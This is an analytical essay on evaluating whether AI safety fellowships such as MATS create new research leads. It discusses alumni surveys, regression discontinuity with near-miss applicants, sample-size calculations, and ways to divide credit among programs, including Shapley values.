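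The summary and the table also disagree on how alumni thought MATS had helped them. The summary says that professional connections and a stronger résumé "dominate the list" and that people named skills less often. In the table, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, more than any other item, while 30 named a stronger résumé, 24 connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The summary may be based on the last three combined, which received 75 mentions. But one person could presumably choose several of them, so those mentions may have come from far fewer than 75 people.

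Either reading would help MATS decide what to offer fellows. Neither is much evidence of leadership, because an engineer on someone else's project also needs skills, contacts and references. The survey also covered funding and publications, which are more closely related to leadership. Identifying leads would also have required asking who chose the research question.

Chris Clay compiled more than 600 alumni profiles from nine fellowships, including some people who had attended more than one. Thomas-Walters considers it the largest such dataset in the field. Clay used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who worked in AI safety. He warned that this judgement was subjective and that readers should treat the results as a rough guide. A commenter who was surprised by the high share in AI safety asked how he had defined it, and Clay said he hadn't used a formal definition.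 He added that MATS had found a similar share among its own alumni. This is mildly reassuring, but the shares could also be similar because both counts were too generous.

Another commenter asked how many alumni worked at the companies building the most advanced AI, and in which roles. Clay estimated that about 4.5% worked at those companies but not on teams explicitly working on safety. The role matters because a "frontier lab" job can involve either research on controlling AI systems or work on making them more powerful. Some MATS alumni in the 2024 survey selected both categories, so a program's success rate can depend on which answer the coder prioritizes.

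Clay's profiles could be more useful for studying leadership than the percentages he drew from them. He started with a list of people, so two coders could apply a stricter test to the same profiles. The data contains personal information, so he shares it only on request.

### What alumni say would have happened

The figures so far describe what alumni did but don't show how much of it the programs caused. To estimate this, programs often ask alumni what would have happened without the program. In MATS's 2024 survey, 78% of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened otherwise.

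The 78% presumably refers only to the respondents who had published on alignment. They were 68% of the 72 respondents, or about 49 people, so 78% of them is about 38. The figure can't refer to all 72 respondents, because 78% of 72 is about 56, which is more than the number who had published.

Combining "possibly" with "probably" also hides most of the information. Suppose the program caused 20% of the publications for which people answered "possibly" and 75% of those for which they answered "probably". If all 78 of these answers per 100 publications were "possibly", the program caused about 16 of the 100, compared with about 59 if all were "probably". Publishing the two answers separately would take no extra work, and asking for a probability would be better still.

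The founders quoted earlier gave the two best-known testimonies. Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, while Hoogland credits it mainly with speeding up Timaeus's agenda and said it was "very hard to say" what influence it had.

Such statements can be good evidence about how a program helped. A founder knows where the co-founders met, who introduced them to their first funder and what other offers they had at the time. An evaluator can check many of those details with the funder or in old emails. If Hobbhahn turned down a job to start Apollo with people he had met at MATS, his claim would be much more convincing.

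But even a founder can't observe what would have happened if he hadn't attended. Alumni may overstate a program's effect out of gratitude or faulty memory, or understate it because they prefer to credit themselves. Hobbhahn has since become a MATS mentor, and MATS uses his statement to recruit applicants. Programs also choose which statements to publish, and they are unlikely to feature a founder who thought the program made no difference.

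Hobbhahn's statement is about an organisation and Hoogland's is about an agenda, so even if both are right, neither shows whether a program produced an additional lead. Without MATS, Apollo might not exist, but Hobbhahn might still have led different research, especially as he had already received a grant for independent work in 2022. Somebody else could have developed Hoogland's agenda while he worked for another person, or he could have led it himself a year later. An evaluator would need to ask each founder whether *he* would have been choosing research questions and raising money for them by a particular date.

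Other respondents gave degrees of confidence. The founder of Cadenza Labs answered that "probably" no version of the organisation would have existed otherwise, while the founder of PRISM Eval chose "possibly" and also reported a gain of more than six months. MATS also asked about harm, which few people would mention unprompted on a form about benefits. One person replied that without MATS they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research, and that they were less than 70% sure this was a change for the better. Counting everyone who changed direction as a success would have missed such doubts.

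In the same survey, 30% of alumni said they would have attended without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argued that such motivated people would probably have found their way into alignment research anyway. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the survey answer is weak evidence for it. Someone might work unpaid because no one else offered comparable mentors, in which case the program could have mattered a great deal. Willingness to work unpaid also depends partly on savings.

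Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI safety courses, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested in the subject, so organisers will never know which later steps it caused. *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, an outside assessment by Arb Research, similarly cautioned that researchers who seemed to advance a lot after the camp may not have needed it to enter the field.

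Evaluators can get a second opinion from whoever made the hiring or funding decision. Thomas-Walters suggested asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if this candidate hadn't applied. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has published similar evidence about its headhunting, reporting 15 cases in which an employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering. For research leads, evaluators could ask the first funder whether the application would have succeeded without the program's name or a mentor's recommendation. Funders can be wrong too, but they have less reason to flatter the program.

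Programs could also test how well applicants predict what they would do without the program. On the application form, organisers could ask everyone what they expect to be doing in 18 months if they are rejected. Most applicants will be rejected, so organisers can later check how many of these predictions came true. If only a quarter of the rejected applicants who expected to be doing independent research are doing it, there is little reason to believe admitted fellows who say they would have done it anyway.

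## Comparing admitted applicants with near misses

Rejected applicants' careers are better evidence of what alumni would have done without a program than alumni's own guesses, provided that the two groups were similar to begin with. In the invented cohort of 40, half the gap between admitted and rejected applicants was a selection effect. An evaluator can shrink that effect by comparing admitted applicants only with near misses, the applicants who fell just below the admission cutoff.

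Thomas-Walters's audit found no program that had published a comparison group. She proposed that AI safety programs start by comparing admitted applicants with near misses, and recommended regression discontinuity, which estimates a program's effect from the change in outcomes at the admission cutoff.

### From application scores to an estimate

Regression discontinuity requires a program that scores every applicant, admits those above a known cutoff, and rejects those below it. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, trace the method to a 1960 article by Thistlethwaite and Campbell. Better applicants are more likely to become leads even without the program, so the share who become leads should rise gradually with the score. If that share jumps at the cutoff, and nothing else changes there, admission must have caused the jump.

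In symbols, with *X* for the score, *c* for the cutoff, and *Y* equal to 1 for people who become leads and 0 for everyone else:

effect at *c* = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

The first term is the value that the share of leads among admitted applicants approaches as scores fall towards the cutoff. The second is the value that the share among rejected applicants approaches as scores rise towards it. The formula gives the program's effect only if the share of leads would not jump at the cutoff in either of two cases, one where the program admitted everybody and one where it admitted nobody. Economists call this assumption continuity.

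Suppose a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 80. Three years later, an evaluator takes the people within ten points of the cutoff and fits one straight line to the rejected applicants and another to the admitted ones:

| Score | Share of leads on the rejected line | Share of leads on the admitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4% | – |
| 80 | 8% | 12% |
| 90 | – | 18% |

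At a score of 80 the lines are four percentage points apart, which is the estimated effect. The evaluator can fit both lines in one equation, where *T* is 1 for admitted applicants and 0 for the rest:

Y = 0.08 + 0.04T + 0.004(X − 80) + 0.002T(X − 80)

The number in front of the first *T* is the jump. The last term lets the two lines have different slopes.

The ten-point limit is called the bandwidth. *Optimal Bandwidth Choice for Robust Bias Corrected Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) describes it as the key choice in the calculation, and *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) explains why it involves a trade-off. A wider bandwidth reduces random error by including more people, but it may bias the estimate because a straight line may fit them badly.

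*The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) recommends algorithms that choose the bandwidth from the data, which prevents an evaluator from trying several bandwidths and keeping the one with the most favorable result. Straight lines are usually better than elaborate curves because the estimate depends entirely on the fitted values at the cutoff, where such curves tend to be unreliable.

### Simple comparisons and lotteries

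An evaluator could compare the two groups directly, without fitting lines. In the example, if applicants are spread evenly over the scores, 15% of the admitted people within ten points of the cutoff become leads, compared with 6% of the rejected ones. This nine-point difference is more than twice the true effect, because the admitted group already had higher scores. Within two points of the cutoff, the figures are 12.6% and 7.6%. The difference of five points is much closer to the true effect, but the comparison includes only a fifth as many people.

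According to Cattaneo and Titiunik, such a comparison requires a window around the cutoff in which admission was as good as random and the score had no connection with later success. Programs can roughly estimate the width of that window from applications that two reviewers scored separately. If reviewers typically differ by six points on the same application, a two-point difference between applicants means very little.

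The program could admit its strongest applicants outright, then hold a lottery among the next group, all of whom its mentors would accept. Admission within that group would be random, so the evaluator wouldn't have to fit any lines, and the result would apply to everyone in the lottery instead of only people at one score. However, the program would have to turn away some people it slightly preferred to those it admitted.

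### Checks on the scores and the groups

A discontinuity study can fail if someone raises particular applicants' scores to get them above the cutoff. Fellowship applicants rarely know their scores, so staff are more likely to do this. A reviewer who knows the cutoff is 80 and likes someone with a 79 may find a reason to add a point. The group just above the cutoff would then include people whom staff believed in for reasons the score doesn't capture.

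Justin McCrary introduced the standard check for tampering in 2008. It looks at how many people have each score. *Donor's Deferral and Return Behavior* (2019) explains that this number should change smoothly at the cutoff. A shortage of people just below the cutoff and a surplus just above it suggest that somebody moved them. The check can miss tampering that goes in both directions. If staff raise five favourites above the cutoff and lower five people they dislike below it, the totals on each side stay the same.

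*The State of Applied Econometrics* also recommends checking whether average background characteristics jump at the cutoff. For a research program, these should include earlier papers, years of experience and whether the person was already a lead. A large jump in any of them is a warning that admitted applicants and near misses may not be comparable, although a small study can easily miss such a jump.

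Evaluators can also repeat the analysis with a false cutoff of 70 or 90, where outcomes should not jump. They can then leave out people right at the real cutoff, where the temptation to tamper with scores is greatest, and check whether the estimate stays about the same.

Programs may also need applicants' consent to reuse the scores, and asking for it years later could bias the comparison. If 80% of admitted applicants agree but only 30% of near misses do, and those 30% are mostly people who stayed in the field, the program will look less effective than it was. Asking on the application form avoids this, because applicants answer before they know whether they got in.

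### Near misses in grant competitions

Research funders have good data for this kind of study, since they score thousands of people and keep the records. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed recent PhDs who had applied for a Veni, a Dutch early-career grant worth €250,000. The Dutch funder awarded it strictly by evaluation score. Bol and colleagues compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked applicants who missed out:

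| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Over eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in later funding than the near misses, not counting the Veni itself. Applicants at other neighbouring ranks didn't differ in this way, so it is unlikely that the winners were simply better. Publications and citations didn't jump at the cutoff before or after the competition. The grant seems to have advanced people's careers without measurably improving their research.

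Part of the gap arose because people who missed out stopped applying. Of the near misses who did apply for a mid-career grant, 25% won one (10 ÷ 40), compared with 44% of the narrow winners (26 ÷ 59). If near misses had applied as often as winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won instead of 10%. On that assumption, the difference in applications explains about five of the 16 percentage points.

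A near-miss study of an AI safety program measures the effect of being admitted compared with being rejected. Suppose 8% of near misses would have become leads if the program had never existed. Rejection discourages some of them, lowering the share to 6%, while admission raises the share of similar applicants to 10%. The study would find a four-point effect, but two of those points would be harm to the people the program rejected. Bol and colleagues suggested that funders tell unsuccessful applicants how close they came. Doing the same might help a program's near misses, which would bring its measured effect closer to its true effect.

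Competition between the groups can also inflate the gap. If an admitted fellow wins a grant that would otherwise have gone to a near miss, the admitted group gains one grant and the comparison group loses one, although the total hasn't changed.

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. It compared 561 who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly lost. The two groups were similar on all 11 characteristics checked, and McCrary's test showed no significant jump in the number of applicants at the funding line.

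A year after losing, the near-miss group had 11.2% fewer active researchers than the winners, and Wang and colleagues estimated that one near miss led to a 12.6% chance of leaving the NIH system for good. But among the researchers who stayed, the near misses did better. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the top 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. Wang and colleagues concluded that an early setback seems to make those who persevere better scientists.

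The two groups were comparable before the decision, but may not have been after some people left. To account for this, Wang and colleagues removed the winners with the fewest highly cited papers until the same share of each group remained, and the near misses were still ahead. This is a serious attempt to deal with the problem, but it doesn't rule out a selection effect.

In a hypothetical example, 100 winners and 100 near misses each include 50 strong and 50 weak researchers, and rejection improves nobody. Thirty winners leave for unrelated reasons, 15 from each half, which leaves 35 strong and 35 weak. Forty near misses leave, all of them weak, which leaves 50 strong and 10 weak. The evaluator then removes ten weak winners to make the groups equal in size. Strong researchers still make up 83% of the remaining near misses (50 ÷ 60) but only 58% of the remaining winners (35 ÷ 60).

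Other researchers later repeated both analyses with 14 funding programs in Europe and North America. Among people near the funding cutoff, 20% of early winners and 18% of near misses went on to win a later grant, a much smaller gap than in the Netherlands. The near misses' citation advantage appeared in the pooled data but varied between funders, and the researchers suspected it came from differences in who chose to reapply.

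Someone evaluating an AI safety program could easily make the mistake of comparing the share of leads among only the alumni and near misses who are still in the field. If rejection drives out the least committed people, the near misses who remain will look impressive. The calculation should include everyone in the original two groups, including those who have left the field.

### When mentors make the decision

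The Dutch grants had a hard cutoff, but AI safety programs often don't. In the empirical research track of MATS's summer 2026 cohort, no score separated the applicants MATS admitted from those it rejected. MATS gave applicants a composite score, weighted 50% for research skills, 35% for technical execution and 15% for soft skills. The score largely determined who reached the final stage, where mentors reviewed applicants and ranked those they might take. According to MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, nearly everyone in the top-scoring fifth reached that stage, but mentors ranked only 29% of them.

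Studying the cutoff for reaching the mentors instead would show only a tiny effect, because most people who cleared it didn't get in. In the second-highest fifth, 58% of applicants reached the final stage and mentors ranked 8.4%, about one in seven of those who reached it. Across all tracks, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 189 ranked applicants, of whom 126 received offers. Clearing the score cutoff may therefore have raised an applicant's chance of an offer by only about ten percentage points. If attending MATS makes a person five points more likely to become a lead, the jump at this cutoff would be about half a point, far too small to detect.

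The other 63 ranked applicants, who went on a waitlist, are a more promising comparison group because a mentor had looked at each of them and considered them good enough to rank. Each mentor's list also has its own cutoff between the last person with an offer and the first without one. An evaluator could line up the lists at their cutoffs and compare the people on either side, much as Bol and colleagues did with ranks.

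Waitlists complicate the comparison because some waitlisted applicants get in when others decline. Those who accept a late offer may be unusually keen, or may have had no better option. Evaluators should therefore group applicants by whether they received an offer in the first round, regardless of what happened later. To allow this, programs need to keep a dated record of first-round decisions.

Some programs admit applicants who meet an absolute standard instead of filling a fixed number of places. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good pointed out that such a program might run with 15 participants if 15 of 100 applicants pass, but would have taken 25 if 25 had passed. A discontinuity study works just as well with this kind of admission, as long as staff fix the standard before they see who falls near it.

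### How many people a study needs

Leads are rare, which makes the program's effect hard to distinguish from luck. Suppose 5% of near misses become leads and admission doubles that to 10%. The usual formula gives the number of people an evaluator needs in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the shares of leads in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from a target of 80% power. Power is the chance that the study will detect the effect if it is real. With these numbers:

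n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

At 63 waitlisted applicants per cohort, MATS would need seven cohorts to collect 430 near misses. A program that admits 40 people per cohort would need 11 cohorts to reach 430 admitted applicants.

Those figures are for a simple comparison of two similar groups. A discontinuity study needs more people because it estimates where each fitted line ends, and a line is least certain at its ends. If scores are spread evenly across the window and everyone counts equally, the variance there is four times that of a simple average:

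1 + (½)² ÷ (1/12) = 1 + 3 = 4

If the window's width is 1, ½ is the distance from its middle to its edge, and 1/12 is the variance of scores spread evenly across it. The evaluator would therefore need about 1,700 people on each side of the cutoff. MATS, the largest program, has had 631 participants in its whole history, so no program could run a study of this size alone.

Evaluators could measure a more common outcome, such as full-time work on AI safety, or a continuous one, such as the time until someone's first job in the field, which Thomas-Walters suggested to Kidd. Either would reduce the sample size needed but wouldn't measure how many people the program turned into leads.

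### Null results from small studies

In the invented cohort, the program raised the share of fellows who became leads from 15% to 25%. Suppose an evaluator compares its 40 fellows with 40 near misses who were exactly as promising, and finds ten leads among the fellows and six among the near misses. The estimate of ten percentage points is correct, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +27, so the evaluator would have to report no statistically significant effect.

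If many evaluators repeated this study with new applicants, only about 20% would find a significant effect, even though the program creates four leads per cohort. A commenter who works at the Centre for Effective Altruism worried, in response to Thomas-Walters's proposal, that a small study might be almost certain to find nothing and that people could conclude a useful program had failed.

Another commenter replied that nobody should draw that conclusion from a non-significant result. To show that a program does little, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. The evaluator chooses in advance the smallest effect worth having, say three points, and checks whether the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. An interval from −7 to +27 is consistent with a program that does harm, one that does nothing and one that creates ten leads per cohort.

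Significant results from small studies tend to overstate the effect. With 40 people in each group, a difference has to be about 17 points or more to count as significant. If the true effect is ten points, a significant positive result would overstate it by about 70% or more.

A small study can still help a funder who has to make a decision anyway. Suppose the funder initially thinks a ten-point effect and no effect are equally likely. Finding ten leads among admitted applicants and six among near misses would be about 1.9 times as likely with a ten-point effect as with no effect, so the funder should raise the probability of the effect from 50% to about 65%. That may be enough to pay for one more cohort, particularly if the evaluation continues.

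### When near misses attend another program

An applicant who just misses one fellowship will often get into another. Suppose 90% of the people admitted to a program attend it or a comparable one, and so do 40% of its near misses. If the share who become leads is three points higher in the admitted group, that difference understates the effect of attending a program, because many of the near misses attended one too.

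An evaluator can correct for this by dividing the difference in leads by the difference in attendance:

effect of attending any program = 3 ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 6 points

An offer changed whether people attended a program in only half the cases, so its effect on those people must have been twice the average effect of an offer. Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning because NIH funding didn't follow the scores perfectly. They predicted funding from which side of the line each applicant fell on, then used those predictions to estimate the effect of funding.

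The correction depends on several assumptions besides the similarity of the two groups:

- *The offer matters only through attendance.* Discouragement would break this assumption. If rejection cost the near misses one point, only two of the three points came from attending, and the corrected effect is 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4 points.
- *The programs are equally effective.* If everyone admitted who attended a program chose this one, and the near misses' alternatives were half as good, the effect of attending this one is 3 ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 4.3 points.
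- *Nobody does the opposite of what the offer encourages.* Some people might attend a program only because another had rejected them, for instance out of determination to prove it wrong. The calculation doesn't allow for them.

Even when all these conditions hold, the six points apply only to people whose attendance depended on the offer. People who would have found a place somewhere without it don't contribute to the estimate.

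The three-point figure is the better guide for a funder deciding whether to close one program while the others stay open, because that program's applicants could still go elsewhere. The six-point figure is more relevant to a funder who supports most of the field's programs and is considering cutting them all.

### The dispute over randomising

A commenter on Thomas-Walters's post, drawing on experience in global health, proposed going further and running a single MATS round that chose randomly among the best applicants. Besides raising the objections about urgency mentioned earlier, Kidd replied that the main clients of MATS are its mentors, who volunteer their time and choose their own fellows. He said the best mentors want to work only with the best people, and MATS can't make them accept anyone else. He considered strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows, so a trial that annoyed them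 could do more harm than its findings would justify.

He also doubted that the answer would be worth much, though it might help donors compare fellowships with academic grants, or AI safety with other causes. The commenter thought a trial would be most useful to MATS. It might show, for example, that fellows get more jobs but not better ones, or that fewer of them go on to make AI systems more powerful.

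Other commenters disagreed about whether a lottery would be fair. One objection was that the strongest applicant could lose a place by chance, which might be a serious setback at that point in a career. Another commenter replied that if there are twice as many good applicants as places, their ranking is mostly noise. A program could explain the rules in advance and give those who lose the draw a certificate saying they qualified. This might make rejection less discouraging, because losing a draw doesn't reflect a person's ability.

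A lottery could respect the mentors' wishes. A mentor who couldn't decide between two applicants for a place could let MATS choose one at random, and would never have to work with someone they had rejected. But MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, so if every mentor did this once, MATS would choose most of the cohort at random. If 20 mentors per cohort volunteered, MATS would need 22 cohorts, or more than seven years, to reach 430 people in each group. Kidd's objection about time is therefore stronger than his objection about mentors, at least for a trial that counts leads at one program.

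Neither objection applies to the study of past cohorts that Thomas-Walters proposed. The commenter who had suggested the trial agreed that programs had no reason not to do this, but considered it much weaker evidence. A program could first run the analysis privately, then hand over its data only if the result was good.

Programs can make it harder to skew or withhold the results. Another participant in the discussion recommended publishing the outcome definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data, and having people classify the outcomes without knowing who was admitted. A program would also have to announce the study at the start, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared.

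### The few who may matter most

Even a perfect discontinuity study measures only the effect on people near the cutoff, and several commenters thought this was the wrong group. The commenter with experience at ML4Good said its programs exist mostly for the best three of about 15 participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. This commenter had never seen anyone from the lowest-rated 10% turn out to be among the top 10%. Comparing the 15th applicant with the 16th would therefore not measure the program's effect on the top three.

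In response to a similar objection, Thomas-Walters said that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. They may do the most valuable work but owe the least of it to the program, which could have its largest effect on applicants near the cutoff. She accepted that the effect estimated at the cutoff isn't the average effect for the cohort. She thought the estimate would help a funder decide whether a program should admit 70 people instead of 60, but not necessarily whether the program should exist.

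Her argument about strong applicants works only if, as applicants get stronger, the share of their work caused by the program falls faster than their productivity rises. Suppose each of the top three fellows does five units of useful research and each of the other 12 does one. If the program caused half of the other 12's work, it added half a unit per person. It would add as much for each of the top three by causing only a tenth of their work. If the top three would have done 80% of their work without the program, it still added one unit each, twice its effect on each of the others.

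If the program added one unit for each of the top three fellows and 0.5 for each of the other 12, it added nine units in total. An evaluator who applied the cutoff estimate of 0.5 to all 15 fellows would get 7.5, which is too low. If the program did nothing for the top three, the true total would be six, and 7.5 would be too high. Applying the cutoff estimate to every fellow can therefore be wrong in either direction, and nobody has published the data needed to say which is more likely.

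This comparison also depends on whether programs can tell which applicants will become top researchers. If first impressions are as unreliable as the ratings of 60 juniors discussed earlier suggest, some future top researchers are near the cutoff, and a large enough study would include them. But a study with 40 people on each side might include one or none, and its result could depend on which side that one person landed on.

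### Pooling several programs

Most of these problems are smaller if programs combine their data. If ten programs each supplied 15 near misses from each of three past cohorts, they would have 450 in total, enough for a simple comparison to detect a rise from 5% to 10%.

The programs wouldn't need to share an application form. The evaluator can measure each applicant's distance from the cutoff in their program and round, estimate the effect separately for each program, and then average the estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Pooling all the applicants directly would be a mistake, because if one program has strong applicants and admits most of them, while another has weak applicants and admits few, the admitted group would look better even if neither program had any effect.

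Some people will appear more than once. A near miss at MATS in January may be admitted to LASR Labs in June, and so be in both groups. The evaluator could use only each person's first application to any of the programs, and count later fellowships as part of that person's outcome. The pooled records would also show which near misses got into other programs, making it easier to correct for their attendance.

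Pooling also helps show whether top participants benefit. An applicant who barely gets into a very selective program might have been one of the strongest at a less selective one. If the effect at the selective program's cutoff is as large as at the others, strong applicants probably benefit too. Differences between the programs themselves could still explain the pattern, so the evaluator would want several programs at each level of selectivity. Cattaneo and Titiunik's review covers designs with several cutoffs and ways of estimating effects further from them.

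Thomas-Walters acknowledged that pooling makes it harder to judge any individual program. An average effect of five points could mean that all ten programs raise the share of leads by about five points, or that five raise it by ten points and the other five have no effect. Separate estimates based on 45 near misses each would be too imprecise to distinguish these cases. A funder could learn whether such programs create leads at all, but would still need a few hundred near misses from each program to know which to fund.

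## Sharing credit among several programs

A pooled study can treat a person's later fellowships as part of the outcome of their first. Programs that publish results separately have no such rule, so two or three of them may claim credit for the same research lead.

Chris Clay's alumni profiles give an idea of how often programs could share credit for the same person. Of 647 current and former fellows, 139 (21.5%) had attended at least one other fellowship. Eighty had attended another before the one he listed them under, and 72 had attended another afterwards, so at least 13 had done both.

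| Fellowship | People | Attended another | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 20.6% | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 20.3% | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 29.8% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 25.4% | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 32.3% | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 21.2% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 25.8% | 16.1% | 9.7% |
| Tarbell | 21 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

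ERA fellows were about twice as likely to attend another fellowship afterwards as to have attended one before, while the reverse was true of MATS fellows. Clay took this as a sign that ERA prepares people for other programs. MATS fellows who want more time can also apply for its extension, which presumably doesn't count as another fellowship.

The most common pairs of programs were MATS with SPAR and GovAI with ERA; 13 people had attended both programs in each pair. Nine had attended both MATS and AI Safety Camp, and nine both GovAI and IAPS, an AI policy fellowship. Seven had attended both MATS and ARENA, and seven both GovAI and Talos.

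The true overlap is probably larger. Some of the 647 were still in their first fellowship and had not had time for another. Also, nine people are counted as having attended both IAPS and GovAI, but only four of the 12 people listed under IAPS had attended any other fellowship, so at least five IAPS fellows seem to be missing from its list.

Nobody has published the overlap among independent leads alone. It could be higher than 21.5% if a second fellowship helps people become leads, or lower if people mostly take a second one because they couldn't find work after the first.

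### Why the claims add up to too much

Suppose three programs each report ten leads, and a funder adds them up to get 30. If 15 of the leads attended one program, six attended two and one attended all three, there are only 22 people. *Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) describes the same mistake at the World Health Organization in the 1990s. Separate groups estimated deaths from separate diseases, and in one poor country the estimates for the four biggest causes of death added up to more than 100% of all deaths.

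Programs could fix this by comparing lists of names. But claims about what each program *caused* can add up to more than the total benefit even when each claim is correct. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of four organisations that are all necessary for a project. Without any one of them, the whole benefit would disappear, so each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole benefit, and the four impacts add up to four times the benefit they produced together.

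Apollo Research may be a real case. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with Apollo's existence. He also says in Bergal (2026), *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, that his earlier personal grants were "super important" because they removed his worries about money and a stable career, and that philanthropists provided Apollo's starting capital. If the grants, MATS and the starting capital were all necessary, three funders could each truthfully claim full credit for Apollo, and adding up their claims would count it three times.

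Correct claims can also add up to too little. If either of two programs would have been enough to turn someone into a lead, neither made a difference because the other existed, so their claims add up to zero. In a debate about double counting among effective altruist organisations, one participant doubted that the organisations' claims came to much more than 100% overall, because the organisations already made some adjustments and missed some of their own effects. That could be true of AI safety programs too, but nobody can check without comparison groups.

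### Ways to divide the credit

Suppose 100 people attend both program A and program B, and 50 of them become leads. Ten would have become leads with neither program, so the two programs together created 40 additional leads. An evaluator could divide the credit in several ways:

- *Full credit to each.* Both programs report 50 leads. This is accurate as a description of their alumni, but the total is 100.
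- *Credit to the first or last program.* One program gets 50 and the other gets nothing. Crediting the first rewards programs that find newcomers, while crediting the last rewards programs that recruit people who were about to succeed anyway. On Clay's figures, the last-program rule would tend to favour MATS over ERA, whatever either of them taught.
- *Equal shares.* Each gets 25. This is simple, but a weekend workshop would get as much credit as a year-long fellowship.
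- *Shares that alumni assign.* Each person divides 100 points among the programs, and the evaluator averages the answers. Alumni know which program introduced them to a co-founder, but they may also give more points to the one they enjoyed or remember best.
- *The loss if one program were removed.* The evaluator estimates how many of the 50 would still have become leads with only the other program.
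- *The Shapley value.* The evaluator estimates how much each program adds in every possible combination, then takes an average.

The first four methods usually start from all 50 observed leads, including the estimated ten who needed neither program. An evaluator using one of these methods should subtract those ten first.

The last two start from additional leads, but they also require knowing how many people would have become leads with each program alone. If 40 of the 100 people would have become leads with either program alone, removing one program loses only ten leads. If neither program alone would have changed anything, removing one loses all 40 additional leads.

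### Calculating the Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups can divide what they produce together. For programs, an evaluator imagines them arriving in every possible order, records how much each one adds to those already present, and averages over the orders. In symbols:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

φᵢ is the credit for program *i*, and *n* is the number of programs. *S* is a group of the other programs, |*S*| is the number of programs in it, and *v*(*S*) is a person's chance of becoming a lead after attending exactly those programs. The sum covers every possible *S*, including the empty group. The exclamation mark means multiplying all the whole numbers up to that one, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which the programs in *S*, and no others, come before *i*.

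With two programs there are only two orders, so the formula becomes:

φ for A = ½[v(A) − v(neither)] + ½[v(both) − v(B)]

In the example above, a person's chance of becoming a lead is 0.1 with neither program and 0.5 with both. If either program alone gives 0.4, the programs largely substitute for each other:

φ = ½(0.4 − 0.1) + ½(0.5 − 0.4) = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2

If either program alone gives 0.1, each works only in combination with the other:

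φ = ½(0.1 − 0.1) + ½(0.5 − 0.1) = 0 + 0.2 = 0.2

The table shows the credit each program gets for the 100 people under the methods that treat both alike:

| Method | If either program alone gives 0.4 | If either program alone gives 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit to each | 50 | 50 |
| Equal shares of all leads | 25 | 25 |
| Loss if one program were removed | 10 | 40 |
| Shapley value | 20 | 20 |

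Only the Shapley values add up to the 40 leads that the two programs created. The losses add up to 20 in one case and 80 in the other.

Splitting the 40 additional leads equally also gives each program 20. The two methods agree here because the programs are equally effective, but they differ when one program does more. If A alone gives 0.3, B alone gives 0.1, and both together still give 0.5, A's Shapley value is ½(0.2) + ½(0.4) = 0.3 and B's is ½(0) + ½(0.2) = 0.1.

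### The case for the Shapley value and the replies

In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) argues that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do less good in total. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can pay for a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can pay for a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. Each has a counterfactual impact of 15 units if they choose the joint project, because it needs them both, but only 10 if they choose separate projects. Maximising counterfactual impact therefore favours the joint project, although it produces 15 units in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value favours the separate projects.

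Sempere recommends the method because its shares add up to the total, equal contributors get equal credit, and it doesn't matter who acted first. A contributor who never adds anything also gets nothing. This last property doesn't follow from the others, though Sempere writes that it does. Dividing the total equally has all the other properties but still gives credit to a program that does nothing. An evaluator who wants the last property has to require it separately.

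Several commenters challenged the method. One, drawing on the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, asked what Bob should do if Alice has already paid for half of the joint project. His $1,000 would now produce 15 units there or 10 elsewhere, but if he simply compared Shapley values, 7.5 against 10, he would choose the less useful option. Another commenter replied that this misapplies the method, because the calculation should treat Alice's payment as fixed. Bob then gets credit for all 15 units and chooses the joint project.

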